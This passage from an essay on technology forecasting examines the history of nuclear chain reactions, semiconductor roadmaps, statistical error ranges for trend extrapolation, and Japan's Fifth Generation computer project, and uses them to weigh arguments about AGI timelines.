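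The remaining problem was to avoid wasting too many neutrons. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that slow neutrons split easily. A reactor therefore needs a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Szilard tried water, which absorbed too many. In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite looked promising, and within days he had found the best layout, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the graphite.

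A roadmap for the reactor existed from that month. Szilard could list its requirements: very pure graphite, tens of tons of uranium, and a pile large enough to keep enough neutrons from escaping. Experimenters could measure how far k fell short of 1. But the plan had no dates and hardly any money.

The path was much less obvious elsewhere. Researchers in Britain and Germany measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and rejected it. The Germans never found the error. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and correctly calculated in 1940 that these would not work with natural uranium. Like the rocket critics, they assumed that the limits of one design applied to all designs, and they did not correct this mistake until spies brought news of the Western reactors in 1943.

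The roadmap for the bomb came later than the one for the reactor. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a bomb would need at least 13 tons of uranium, far too much for any aircraft of the time to carry. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235, split by fast neutrons, would need only "something like a pound or two". Their estimate was too low, but it made a bomb look practical, and the British government set up a committee called MAUD to study it. By July 1941 the committee had estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, its explosive yield and the cost.

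MAUD was much more accurate about the physics than about the cost. It estimated a yield about a quarter of the Hiroshima bomb's, but the American plants for uranium-235 cost more than 40 times its estimate. The list of steps to a bomb was also incomplete. American planners committed to a plutonium bomb before learning that it would fizzle unless explosives crushed the plutonium very quickly. Ord thinks they might have abandoned plutonium if they had known this earlier.

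Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The Nuclear Museum lists boron among the obstacles, because it contaminates ordinary graphite and absorbs neutrons. The reactor reached a neutron multiplication factor (k) of about 1.0006 and produced half a watt.

### How Russell and Yudkowsky use the story

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells the story as a warning to people who think AGI is impossible or very far away. In his version, releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than a day. The Human Journey's page about his book *Human Compatible* quotes his conclusion: "Betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake."

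Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, makes a more detailed argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). People who say that a technology is fifty years away often mean only that they do not see how to build it, and they can feel the same way when it is two years away. Yudkowsky thinks Rutherford judged the future by how hard it was to split atoms with the tools of 1933. When a technology arrives also depends on what the best-informed people know, so the ignorance of an average expert is weak evidence. Yudkowsky accepts that some people who say "fifty years" are right, but argues that neither they nor their listeners can tell whether they are.

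Russell's version makes the discovery seem too quick. According to the historian Bernstein's *Leo Szilard* (1987), Szilard's idea came five years before the discovery of fission, nine before the first reactor and twelve before the bomb. In a day, Szilard replaced "nobody knows how" with a specific condition that an element might or might not meet. This was progress, because experimenters now knew what to measure. But if no element had met the condition, his patent would have been a curiosity. Missing steps that nobody finds don't become famous stories, so this case doesn't show how often people find them.

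Yudkowsky's main example from the period is Fermi, who he says was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. The figure comes from Szilard's recollection of a conversation about a month before the March experiment. Szilard had asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi about bombs, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When they asked why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, which he put at 10 percent.

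Nobody had yet looked for the neutrons. Fermi set up his own experiment, found them, and went on to work on the reactor. He had guessed at an unmeasured quantity and dropped the guess within weeks, rather than holding a settled view that reactors were decades away. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in 1940 that nuclear power would take fifty years if it was possible at all, but says he has lost the citation.

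Fermi's ten percent estimate for a chain reaction was not obviously foolish. Uranium-235 is the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction with slow neutrons, so the world came quite close to having no such material. But Fermi could have given more weight to Szilard's argument about surplus neutrons.

Szilard is a better example for Yudkowsky than Fermi. He had thought about chain reactions longer than anyone and wanted one to work, but he gave up in the same month as the discovery that made it possible. His pessimism did not show that a chain reaction was far off. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. A forecaster extrapolating from past explosives would therefore also have missed the bomb.

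The argument is much weaker for the years after April 1939. By then anyone could read the French measurements in *Nature*, and on 29 April the *New York Times* ran an article about the possibility of large fission explosions. Hiroshima surprised the public mainly because governments had hidden the work. Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were building a bomb, because well-known scientists had stopped publishing.

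This history is a good reason not to assume that a technology is far off just because nobody knows how to build it, but it isn't evidence that AGI is near. Anyone using it to argue for that would need AI equivalents of the specific mechanism and known source of energy that Szilard had.

### What to believe in 1933

Rutherford's claims sometimes went beyond bombardment. In a passage that the editors of Szilard's *Reminiscences* quote from a biography, he says that physicists cannot control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent, and adds, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so." He needed an argument covering every possible method to support "ever", but had one only for the method in use. In Clarke's terms this was mostly a failure of imagination, since fission was still unknown. That only partly excuses him, because he knew about neutrons and chemists already knew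 about chemical chain reactions.

A reasonable person in September 1933 would have believed that nuclear energy existed, that bombardment would never supply it cheaply, and that nobody knew another way to get it. Any date for a working reactor would have been a guess, and either a 5% or a 1% chance of one within ten years would have been a defensible forecast. Even Szilard, when he first heard of fission, thought nuclear power would cost too much, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

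At either of those odds, £2,000 was a small price for testing the elements. Rabi made a similar point to Fermi in 1939, saying that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, and Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions, so they might have disagreed about what to do even if they had agreed on the odds.

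It is less clear how much good the precautions did. Katja Grace examined them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her results. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. But his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His campaign to stop physicists from publishing probably slowed the German project somewhat, though that project fell far behind for other reasons. The letter he and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the American project's later acceleration. Ord gives much of the credit for that to Mark Oliphant, a physicist who flew from Britain in 1941 to ask why the Americans had not answered the MAUD report. Oliphant found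 that the committee's chairman had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists.

### The five questions in 1933 and 1939

| Question | September 1933 | July 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Does known law permit it? | The energy was there, but perhaps no element could sustain a chain reaction | Very probably, given the neutron counts |
| Does nature contain an example? | Radioactivity, but no known chain reaction | The same |
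| Has anyone named the steps? | No, the element was missing | Yes for a reactor, not yet for a bomb |
| Does the tracked measure follow the capability? | There was nothing to measure | Yes, k does |
| Is someone paying for the work? | No | Barely |

A nuclear chain reaction had occurred in nature, but nobody knew this until 1972, when French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained one about two billion years earlier.

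The answer about measurement changed most. Power output would have been a useless measure, because it stays near zero until the neutron multiplication factor, k, reaches 1. But experimenters could tell from k how far they still had to go. Fermi's group got 0.87 from its first lattice in 1941, when the American programme was still a poorly funded committee project. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before it fully committed in September 1942, and about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

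## The semiconductor roadmap, 1965 to 2026: how far extrapolation can be trusted

Szilard's 1939 plan for a reactor had a good way to measure progress but no dates. Chipmakers have worked with both a measure and target dates for decades, so their record is one of the best tests of how far a forecaster can trust a trend.

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wiring between them. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but it also raises the chance of a fault that ruins the chip, so beyond some number the cost per component rises. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number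 had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

Moore drew his line through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, but he also checked that its endpoint was physically reasonable. Manufacturers could already place components finely enough to fit 65,000 into a quarter of a square inch, and no law of nature limited the share of chips that came out working. His forecast was slightly high. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years, not the ten he predicted.

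In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips had multiplied the number by about 20 and finer lines by about 32, which together make a factor of 640. The total growth was a factor of about 65,000, and the remaining factor of 100 came from cleverer designs that wasted less space. By 1975 the best memory chips had hardly any space left to save, and Moore thought better design could add another factor of four at most. Larger chips and finer lines alone had doubled the number about every 21 months, so he predicted the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980.

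The 1975 forecast was better than the 1965 one because Moore knew what was driving the curve and could see that one of the causes was running out. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) charts the transistor count of the largest microprocessors, which rose from about 2,300 in 1971 to 58 billion in 2021. Voronoi's *Moore's Law has held true for more than half a century* calculates a doubling time of 2.03 years.

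### From one man's forecast to an industry's plan

A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and software from many suppliers, all in the same year. So in 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association organised a shared roadmap that looked 15 years ahead, with new versions in 1994 and 1997. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) had 839 expert contributors.

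In the first table, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), the smallest features on a chip were to shrink from 500 nanometres in 1992 to 100 in 2007. Manufacturers did better, reaching 65 nanometres by 2007, but they fell behind on memory. The table listed four-gigabit memory chips for 2004, while the standard product in 2005 was still one gigabit.

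Each row of an ITRS table was a technical requirement and each column was a year. One row of the 2001 edition gave the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. It was 65 nanometres in 2001, and the table had it falling to 25 in 2007 and 9 in 2016. The colour of each cell gave the state of knowledge:

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| White | Engineers know how to manufacture it and are refining the method |
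| Yellow | Engineers know how to manufacture it |
| Red | Nobody knows how to manufacture it |

A red cell marks a missing step and the date by which it is needed. The editors warned readers not to treat every number as "on the road to sure implementation". In the slide deck *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002) also defined a red cell as something that requires billions of dollars of research.

The industry called it a "Red Brick Wall" when many rows turned red in the same year. The 1999 edition put the wall at 2005. The 2001 ITRS moved the date up from 2005 to 2003, because manufacturers were shrinking their chips faster than planned and would run out of known methods sooner.

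Strictly speaking, every chip beyond the wall was a speculative technology. Manufacturers nevertheless built most of them roughly on time.

### Getting past the wall in lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. The narrowest half-pitch they can print, meaning half the distance from one line to the next, is

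R = k₁ λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. In air NA cannot exceed 1, so light of 193 nanometres, the standard from the early 2000s, cannot print a half-pitch below about 48 nanometres. But according to Nanowerk (2014), engineers in the late 1990s thought this light would already be inadequate much below 100 nanometres.

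The plan was to use machines with 157-nanometre light until extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, was ready in about 2005 or 2006. But air and glass absorb extreme-ultraviolet light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and focus with mirrors, and for years nobody could make a light source bright enough to expose wafers at a useful rate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV is so difficult* reported that EUV was still not in production after billions of dollars of funding, and that Intel and Samsung hoped to use it in 2018 or 2019. *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Is – Finally – Ready* (Hogan, 2019) reported that speakers at a conference in February 2019 said EUV could go into production. By that December the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was using it in high volume, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (2019).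 EUV therefore reached production about 13 years later than planned.

Chips kept shrinking in the meantime because engineers found ways to keep using the old light. One was to put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which allows NA to exceed 1. The Dutch company ASML introduced its first such machine in 2003 and its first for volume production in 2006. In 2007 it shipped one with an NA of 1.35, which lowers the limit from 48 nanometres to about 36. The water also made the 157-nanometre machines unnecessary, and the industry dropped them. Manufacturers then went below 36 nanometres by splitting a dense pattern into two or more sparse ones and printing them in turn, which adds steps and cost. TSMC planned to use this method as far as the generation it called 7 nanometres.

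Engineers in the 1990s correctly predicted that 193-nanometre light in air would eventually be unable to print smaller features, but they misjudged what would replace it and were off by more than a decade on when extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography would be ready. These errors hardly affected the forecast of density, because any method of printing smaller lines would do. A trend can continue without an expected technology when there are several possible alternatives.

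### The clock-speed miss

A processor works in time with a clock, so a faster clock means more operations per second. In 2001 the roadmap's clock-speed forecasts looked reliable. The 1999 edition had forecast 2.1 gigahertz (billion ticks per second) for that year, and the trade site Design & Reuse reported that manufacturers were reaching it. Later editions were much less accurate. The forecasts in the table below come from the 2001 edition, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) and the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007). The last column uses the figure in *Dennard scaling*, a post by jpluimers (2025) that quotes Wikipedia.

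| Year | Forecast in 2001 | Forecast in 2005 | Forecast in 2007 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 9.3 GHz | 4.7 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 15.1 GHz | 5.9 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 39.7 GHz | 9.2 GHz | about 4 GHz |

The roadmap's 2005 edition forecast a clock speed for 2016 that was ten times too high, and it forecast 73 gigahertz for 2020. Its editors had raised the 2016 figure by more than a third around the time clock speeds stopped rising. Even the corrected forecast of 2007 was more than double the actual speed.

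The cause was heat. A transistor that switches f times a second at voltage V uses power of roughly

P = C V² f

where C is its capacitance, a measure of how much charge it has to move for each volt. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 70 percent. Capacitance falls to 70 percent, and if they also lower the voltage to 70 percent, the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power then falls to 49 percent. Its area also falls to 49 percent, so the chip produces the same heat per square centimetre as before, while running faster. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. Moore had relied on the same relationship in 1965, when he dismissed worries about heat because smaller circuits could run faster "for the same power per unit area".

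This works only while the voltage keeps falling. Lower voltages require transistors that turn on more easily, which also leak more current when they are off. Lowering the turn-on voltage by a tenth of a volt increases this leakage roughly tenfold. By the mid-2000s leakage was using so much power that voltages could hardly fall further. If the voltage stays fixed while engineers shrink and speed up the transistors as before, heat per square centimetre doubles with each generation. The chip designer Naffziger (2006) warned in a talk that raising the voltage to reach a higher speed increases power use in proportion to the square of the voltage.

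The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) projected that high-performance chips would run at 0.4 volts in 2016, and the 2007 edition raised this to 0.8. Doubling the voltage quadruples the power at a given clock speed. But the working groups had based their clock speed projections on how fast a single transistor could switch, which kept improving by about 17 percent a year. The 2007 ITRS kept the 17 percent for transistors but cut the growth in clock speed to 8 percent a year, so that a chip would stay within about 200 watts.

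The density forecast was much more accurate. The 2005 ITRS predicted that a 2016 chip would have 17.7 billion transistors on 620 square millimetres. *Looking to the Future*, an article on the last ITRS report, describes a graphics processor Nvidia sold in 2016 with 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, about 14 percent less dense than predicted. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on a chip and run them in parallel. This helps with tasks that can be split up this way, including training AI models, but does little for a program that has to take one step at a time.

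Other forecasters had meanwhile used the ITRS clock-speed forecasts. According to the source note for Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the data up to 1999 are historical and those for 2001 to 2016 come from the ITRS. A reader could mistake those fifteen years of forecasts for evidence of a measured trend.

### What it cost to stay on the line

The ITRS was partly a set of goals, written "in the spirit of a challenge" to identify what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. The committee that set the headline numbers based them partly on the commercial value of keeping up the historical pace, hoping to balance the technical groups' tendency to be conservative.

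An industry roadmap can help bring about the progress it predicts. If a supplier believes that chipmakers will need a new machine in 2007, it has a reason to finish the machine by then, which lets the chipmakers keep to the schedule. A chipmaker that doubts the schedule still has to assume that its rivals will keep to it. The accuracy of the density forecasts is therefore only partly evidence that technology is predictable, because thousands of people were working to meet them. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend in a field without a shared roadmap can't count on this effect.

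The industry's commitment to the roadmap was not always enough to meet its targets, as the clock speeds show. The industry also missed targets where the cost was unattractive. The 2005 edition forecast that factories would move from wafers 300 millimetres across to 450 in 2012, but they were still using 300 in 2016.

Keeping up with Moore's law also became steadily harder. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The trend looked steady only because research effort grew by about 7 percent a year.

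The industry knew this could not continue forever. The 2001 roadmap said that most people in the industry found it hard to imagine affording another 15 years of rising equipment and factory costs. As the AI critic Adam Becker emphasises, exponential trends end. Forecasters may get no warning of this if they track only the output, but rising costs can show that a trend is becoming harder to sustain.

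### Chip roadmaps in 2026

The ITRS ended with its 2016 report. The engineering association IEEE runs its successor, *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023), which takes heat into account from the start. Its 2020 edition (IEEE, 2020) charts both the highest clock speed a chip could reach and the average speed it can sustain without overheating.

Companies also publish their own plans, which outsiders find harder to check because the names of chip generations no longer correspond to any measurement. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* explains that "7 nanometres" or "3 nanometres" now refers only to a particular manufacturer's process, and that similar machines can make chips of different generations. The EUV machines of 2019 could print features of about 13 nanometres.

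The next step is High-NA, an EUV machine with a wider lens opening. In 2019 ASML expected to bring it to market by 2023. The timeline in manishklach's *Inside ASML* gives 2023 as the date of the first model and 2025 or 2026 as the expected date of high-volume use. The schedule for introducing High-NA has therefore held up far better than the one for the original EUV machine.

### How wide the range should be

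The 2005 roadmap forecast a clock speed of 39,683 megahertz for 2016, with no error range. Statisticians can estimate how wide that range should have been by testing the same kind of forecast on many technologies.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies. They tested six proposed laws by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from only the data available at a past date and comparing them with what happened next. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, did best. The generalised form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind, according to a passage quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019).

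The two laws are hard to tell apart because total production usually grows exponentially. When it does, a cost that follows Wright's law also falls exponentially with time, as Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction by a similar amount. But if people stopped buying, progress would stop under Wright's law and continue under Moore's.

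Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, added a range of error. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Later years do not undo a shock, so a bad year raises the whole future path. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is approximately

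K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift, which carries into every year of the forecast. This term grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as the record gets longer.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. The errors were larger than this simple formula predicts, because a bad year tends to follow another bad year. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the errors grew with the forecast horizon about as predicted. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was somewhat slower on average than forecast.

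Their worked example is the solar panel. It cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year, with K of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes on record. Their full formula gives these ranges, in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Middle forecast | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

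By 2030 the top of the range is about 60 times the bottom, so a forecaster in 2013 could say little about how much cheaper solar panels would get. The forecaster could still be fairly confident that they would get cheaper, since the method gives only about a 5 percent chance that they would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

At 10 percent a year, the distance from the middle forecast for 2030 to either end of the range is about 20 years of normal progress. The same calculation for the price of a transistor gives about six and a half years. Transistor prices fluctuate more from year to year, but they also fall much faster, so an error of a given size amounts to fewer years of progress. The error in a date forecast by extending a trend therefore depends on how large the fluctuations are compared with the average speed.

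These results are for technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. For decades, experts had underestimated its American costs by a factor of about three. In 1956, when the first commercial nuclear plant opened, a solar panel cost $256 per watt. Nobody could have known from a price series which of the two would get cheaper. The method also requires a price series, so it can't give a date for a machine that nobody has built.

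### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel scored all of them. The panel judged fewer than half to be good forecasts that came true in time. But it judged about 80 percent of those in computing and communications correct, far more than in any other field.

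The economist John Kay's examples of failed forecasts include cities lit by artificial moons, undersea colonies and automated grocery stores. The stores were technically feasible, but customers did not want them. Kay notes that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Steady improvement in the underlying components probably explains much of the difference. Most of the computing forecasts needed only cheaper and smaller electronics, but no similar trend was making undersea colonies easier to build.

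A complete list like this is better evidence than a collection of famous cases such as Clarke's, which leaves out the pessimists who were right. If experts call a thousand inventions impossible and are right about 950, only the fifty mistakes become anecdotes, and people who know only the anecdotes conclude that experts who say "impossible" are always wrong. Collections of failed promises, such as flying cars, mislead in the opposite direction. Kahn and Wiener wrote their list before anyone knew the results, so it includes their failures as well as their successes.

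The list is biased because Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they expected, so the score measures the optimism of two futurists and leaves out whatever they failed to imagine. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) used a wider sample of predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Experts did little better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change, which counts against treating "it won't happen" as the safe default. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

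More recent assessments of forecasts have been no more favorable. The software engineer Dan Luu graded several well-known futurists' records and gave Kurzweil 7 percent, partly because Kurzweil assumed that exponential progress would continue. Kurzweil had graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 78 percent as entirely correct. The sets of predictions differ, but the size of the gap suggests that scores depend heavily on who does the grading and how generously they read vague wording. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, from 2017, finds that MIT's *Technology Review* did poorly at picking breakthrough technologies. The paper suggests that forecasters would do better to watch for components that are already improving quickly than for new scientific discoveries.

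### The five questions in 2005

In 2005 known physics allowed much denser chips. It also allowed faster transistors, but a chip with billions of them switching at 40 gigahertz could not have been cooled at a reasonable price. Engineers had no natural transistors to copy, but as with rockets, this did little to hinder them.

The roadmap gave its steps names, dates and colours, including the steps that nobody knew how to take. No other case here has a more detailed plan. The detail made EUV's delays easy to see, but the working groups still left heat out of the clock-speed calculation.

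For decades, the number of transistors on a chip was a good guide to how fast it would run an ordinary program. From about 2005, the count kept doubling but the speed of a single processor improved much more slowly, so the transistor trend became a worse guide to the capability that many people tracking it cared about. Similarly, an AI scaling law could continue to predict a model's error accurately but become a worse guide to what the model can do.

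Chipmakers had ample funding for the work because each generation of chips earned money that helped pay for the next, whereas Goddard and Szilard had to look for patrons before they had anything to sell.

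## Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1982 to 1992: targets met, purpose missed

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a ten-year project to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. The Fifth Generation project had government money from the start, as well as a timetable and numerical targets. Its engineers met their main target for speed, but they did not build the computers the plan described.

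The name "Fifth Generation" came from the practice of classifying computers by their components. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second used transistors, and the third and fourth used increasingly dense chips. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted the fifth to differ in purpose as well, with machines designed to reason rather than calculate.

### The plan

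The project's planners held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. The stages and budgets below come from an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, reprinted in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*.

| Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Basic technologies | 8 billion yen |
| 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 billion yen |
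| 1989–92 | A complete prototype | about 25 billion yen |

The last stage includes an eleventh year, which the project added for evaluation and improvements. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. MITI set up a research institute, ICOT, which borrowed its staff from Japanese computer companies.

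The plan had 27 linked projects, most of them with numerical targets and schedules. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, a survey from about 1984, lists the targets for the abilities that users would notice:

| Ability | Target |
|---|---|
| Translation | A vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy, at no more than 30 percent of the cost of human translation |
| Question answering | 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
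| Speech recognition | 10,000 words |
| Picture storage | 100,000 pictures, any of them retrievable in a tenth of a second |
| The board game Go | Amateur grade 1 |

Gaines, a computer scientist in Canada, called the targets for question answering and speech "not very demanding", with some justification. One expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, already used about 2,500 rules to configure computers. Japanese researchers had reported 93 percent accuracy in recognising speech from a vocabulary of nearly 2,000 words.

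### Logical inferences per second

According to the project's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the core of future computing would be "logical inference using knowledgebases". A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules. In logic programming, a programmer writes the facts and rules, and the computer works out how to answer questions from them. The project began with Prolog, a European logic programming language.

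Suppose a program contains two facts and a rule:

- Aiko is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Chie.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

A user asks whether Aiko is Chie's grandparent. The program matches the question to the rule's conclusion and replaces it with two smaller questions, whether Aiko is a parent of someone and whether that person is a parent of Chie. The first fact answers the first question and identifies the person as Ben, and the second fact answers the other. Each match with a fact or rule is one logical inference, so the answer takes three.

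Engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. According to Thornburg's *The Fifth Generation* (1983), an Apple II ran at about 100 LIPS in 1983 and big computers at no more than 100,000. ICOT aimed for 100 million to 1 billion LIPS from a prototype with a thousand processors working in parallel.

Prolog was poorly suited to parallel machines, so the researchers replaced it. If one rule fails, a Prolog program goes back and tries another. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that a program in the new languages instead runs only the first rule whose opening test succeeds. ICOT based its own language, KL1, on this approach. The speeds that engineers reported in 1992 therefore measure steps in a language without Prolog's automatic search through alternatives.

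### What ICOT delivered

Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) report in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* that the parallel machines reached 150 million inferences per second. This was near the bottom of the planned range but 1,500 times Thornburg's figure for the big computers of 1983. Furukawa's account implies about 200,000 inferences per second per processor, which suggests ICOT needed several hundred processors rather than the full thousand.

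The software was at least as impressive. ICOT's researchers wrote a complete operating system, about 133,000 lines long, in the logic programming language KL1. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, says that most computer scientists had thought logic too slow and unsuitable for such work.

The project did much worse at delivering the abilities it had promised. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) reported that the machine project leaders showed to American scientists that year "doesn't talk". Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, said that the main goal was now parallel processing, not language comprehension. By 1992 ICOT had programs for legal reasoning, theorem proving and genetic data, but Feigenbaum found that all the applications were demonstrations and that nobody had deployed them. In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*,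 Michard (1992) judged them to be of high quality but noted that researchers elsewhere had built similar ones on ordinary computers.

Bibel argues that the planners included a vision for political reasons and the public mistook it for a set of targets. He says the project met all its core milestones. His argument is a fair reply to critics who held ICOT to the planners' talk of computers whose intelligence would "match that of a human being". It is less convincing about translation, because the plan specified the vocabulary, accuracy and cost.

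### Why faster inference did not bring understanding

A program can only draw inferences from facts and rules it already has. Japanese has separate words for the bird and the machine, so translating "the crane lifted the container" requires knowing that birds don't lift containers. A program without that rule can't work out which word to use, however fast it runs. Someone has to write the rule, and then another to identify the bird in "the crane lifted its head".

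The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made this objection to machine translation in the 1960s. Gaines quotes him as saying that authors write for readers who have background knowledge and can reason plausibly from it. Gaines thought the problem was no longer insurmountable but still very difficult. The expert systems of the time avoided it by covering very narrow subjects. One that diagnosed lung disorders used 55 rules, and one for microbial diseases used about 400. A list of similar size could not cover everything a person might mention in conversation.

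Much everyday knowledge is also hard to express in standard logic, in which a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion. People told that Pingu is a bird conclude that Pingu can fly, then change their minds when they learn that Pingu is a penguin. Prolog has a related weakness. It treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so a program with no information about a shop's opening hours may conclude that the shop is closed. Researchers knew about these problems in 1984, but their solutions were incomplete.

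Extra speed helps little even when the rules are good. If ten rules could apply at every step, a program that tries them all needs ten times as many inferences to search one step further, so a machine a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

Ordinary processors were catching up with the special ones. Stevens, in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, asked whether knowledge-based systems performed better on special hardware than on general-purpose hardware, and answered "NO". This was an expert's judgement, since Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, understood that ICOT had not yet systematically compared the two. But the pace of chip development supported it. Furukawa reports that the number of gates on a chip was quadrupling every three years. If ordinary processors gained speed at that rate, they would overtake a special design with a tenfold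 lead in about five years, unless its makers kept improving it. Manufacturers of ordinary processors could also spread the cost of each improvement over far more customers.

The special hardware also kept people from using the software, which ran well only on ICOT's machines. According to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), Japanese companies refused to turn those machines into products. In 1993 a two-year follow-on project began moving the software to ordinary Unix computers.

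### The alarm abroad

Foreign governments and companies responded to the plan years before there was a machine to test. Gaines wrote that the plan had "shocked a drowsy West" and that people found it credible because of Japan's record in cars and semiconductors. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which Thornburg described as "a call to arms". Thornburg also reported a consensus that the project would change the nature of computing even if it missed its goals.

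American companies formed a research consortium in Texas. The US Defense Department began a programme to develop intelligent systems, including self-driving tanks. It spent about $1 billion on the programme over ten years, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. Britain started the Alvey Programme, and other European countries founded their own institutes.

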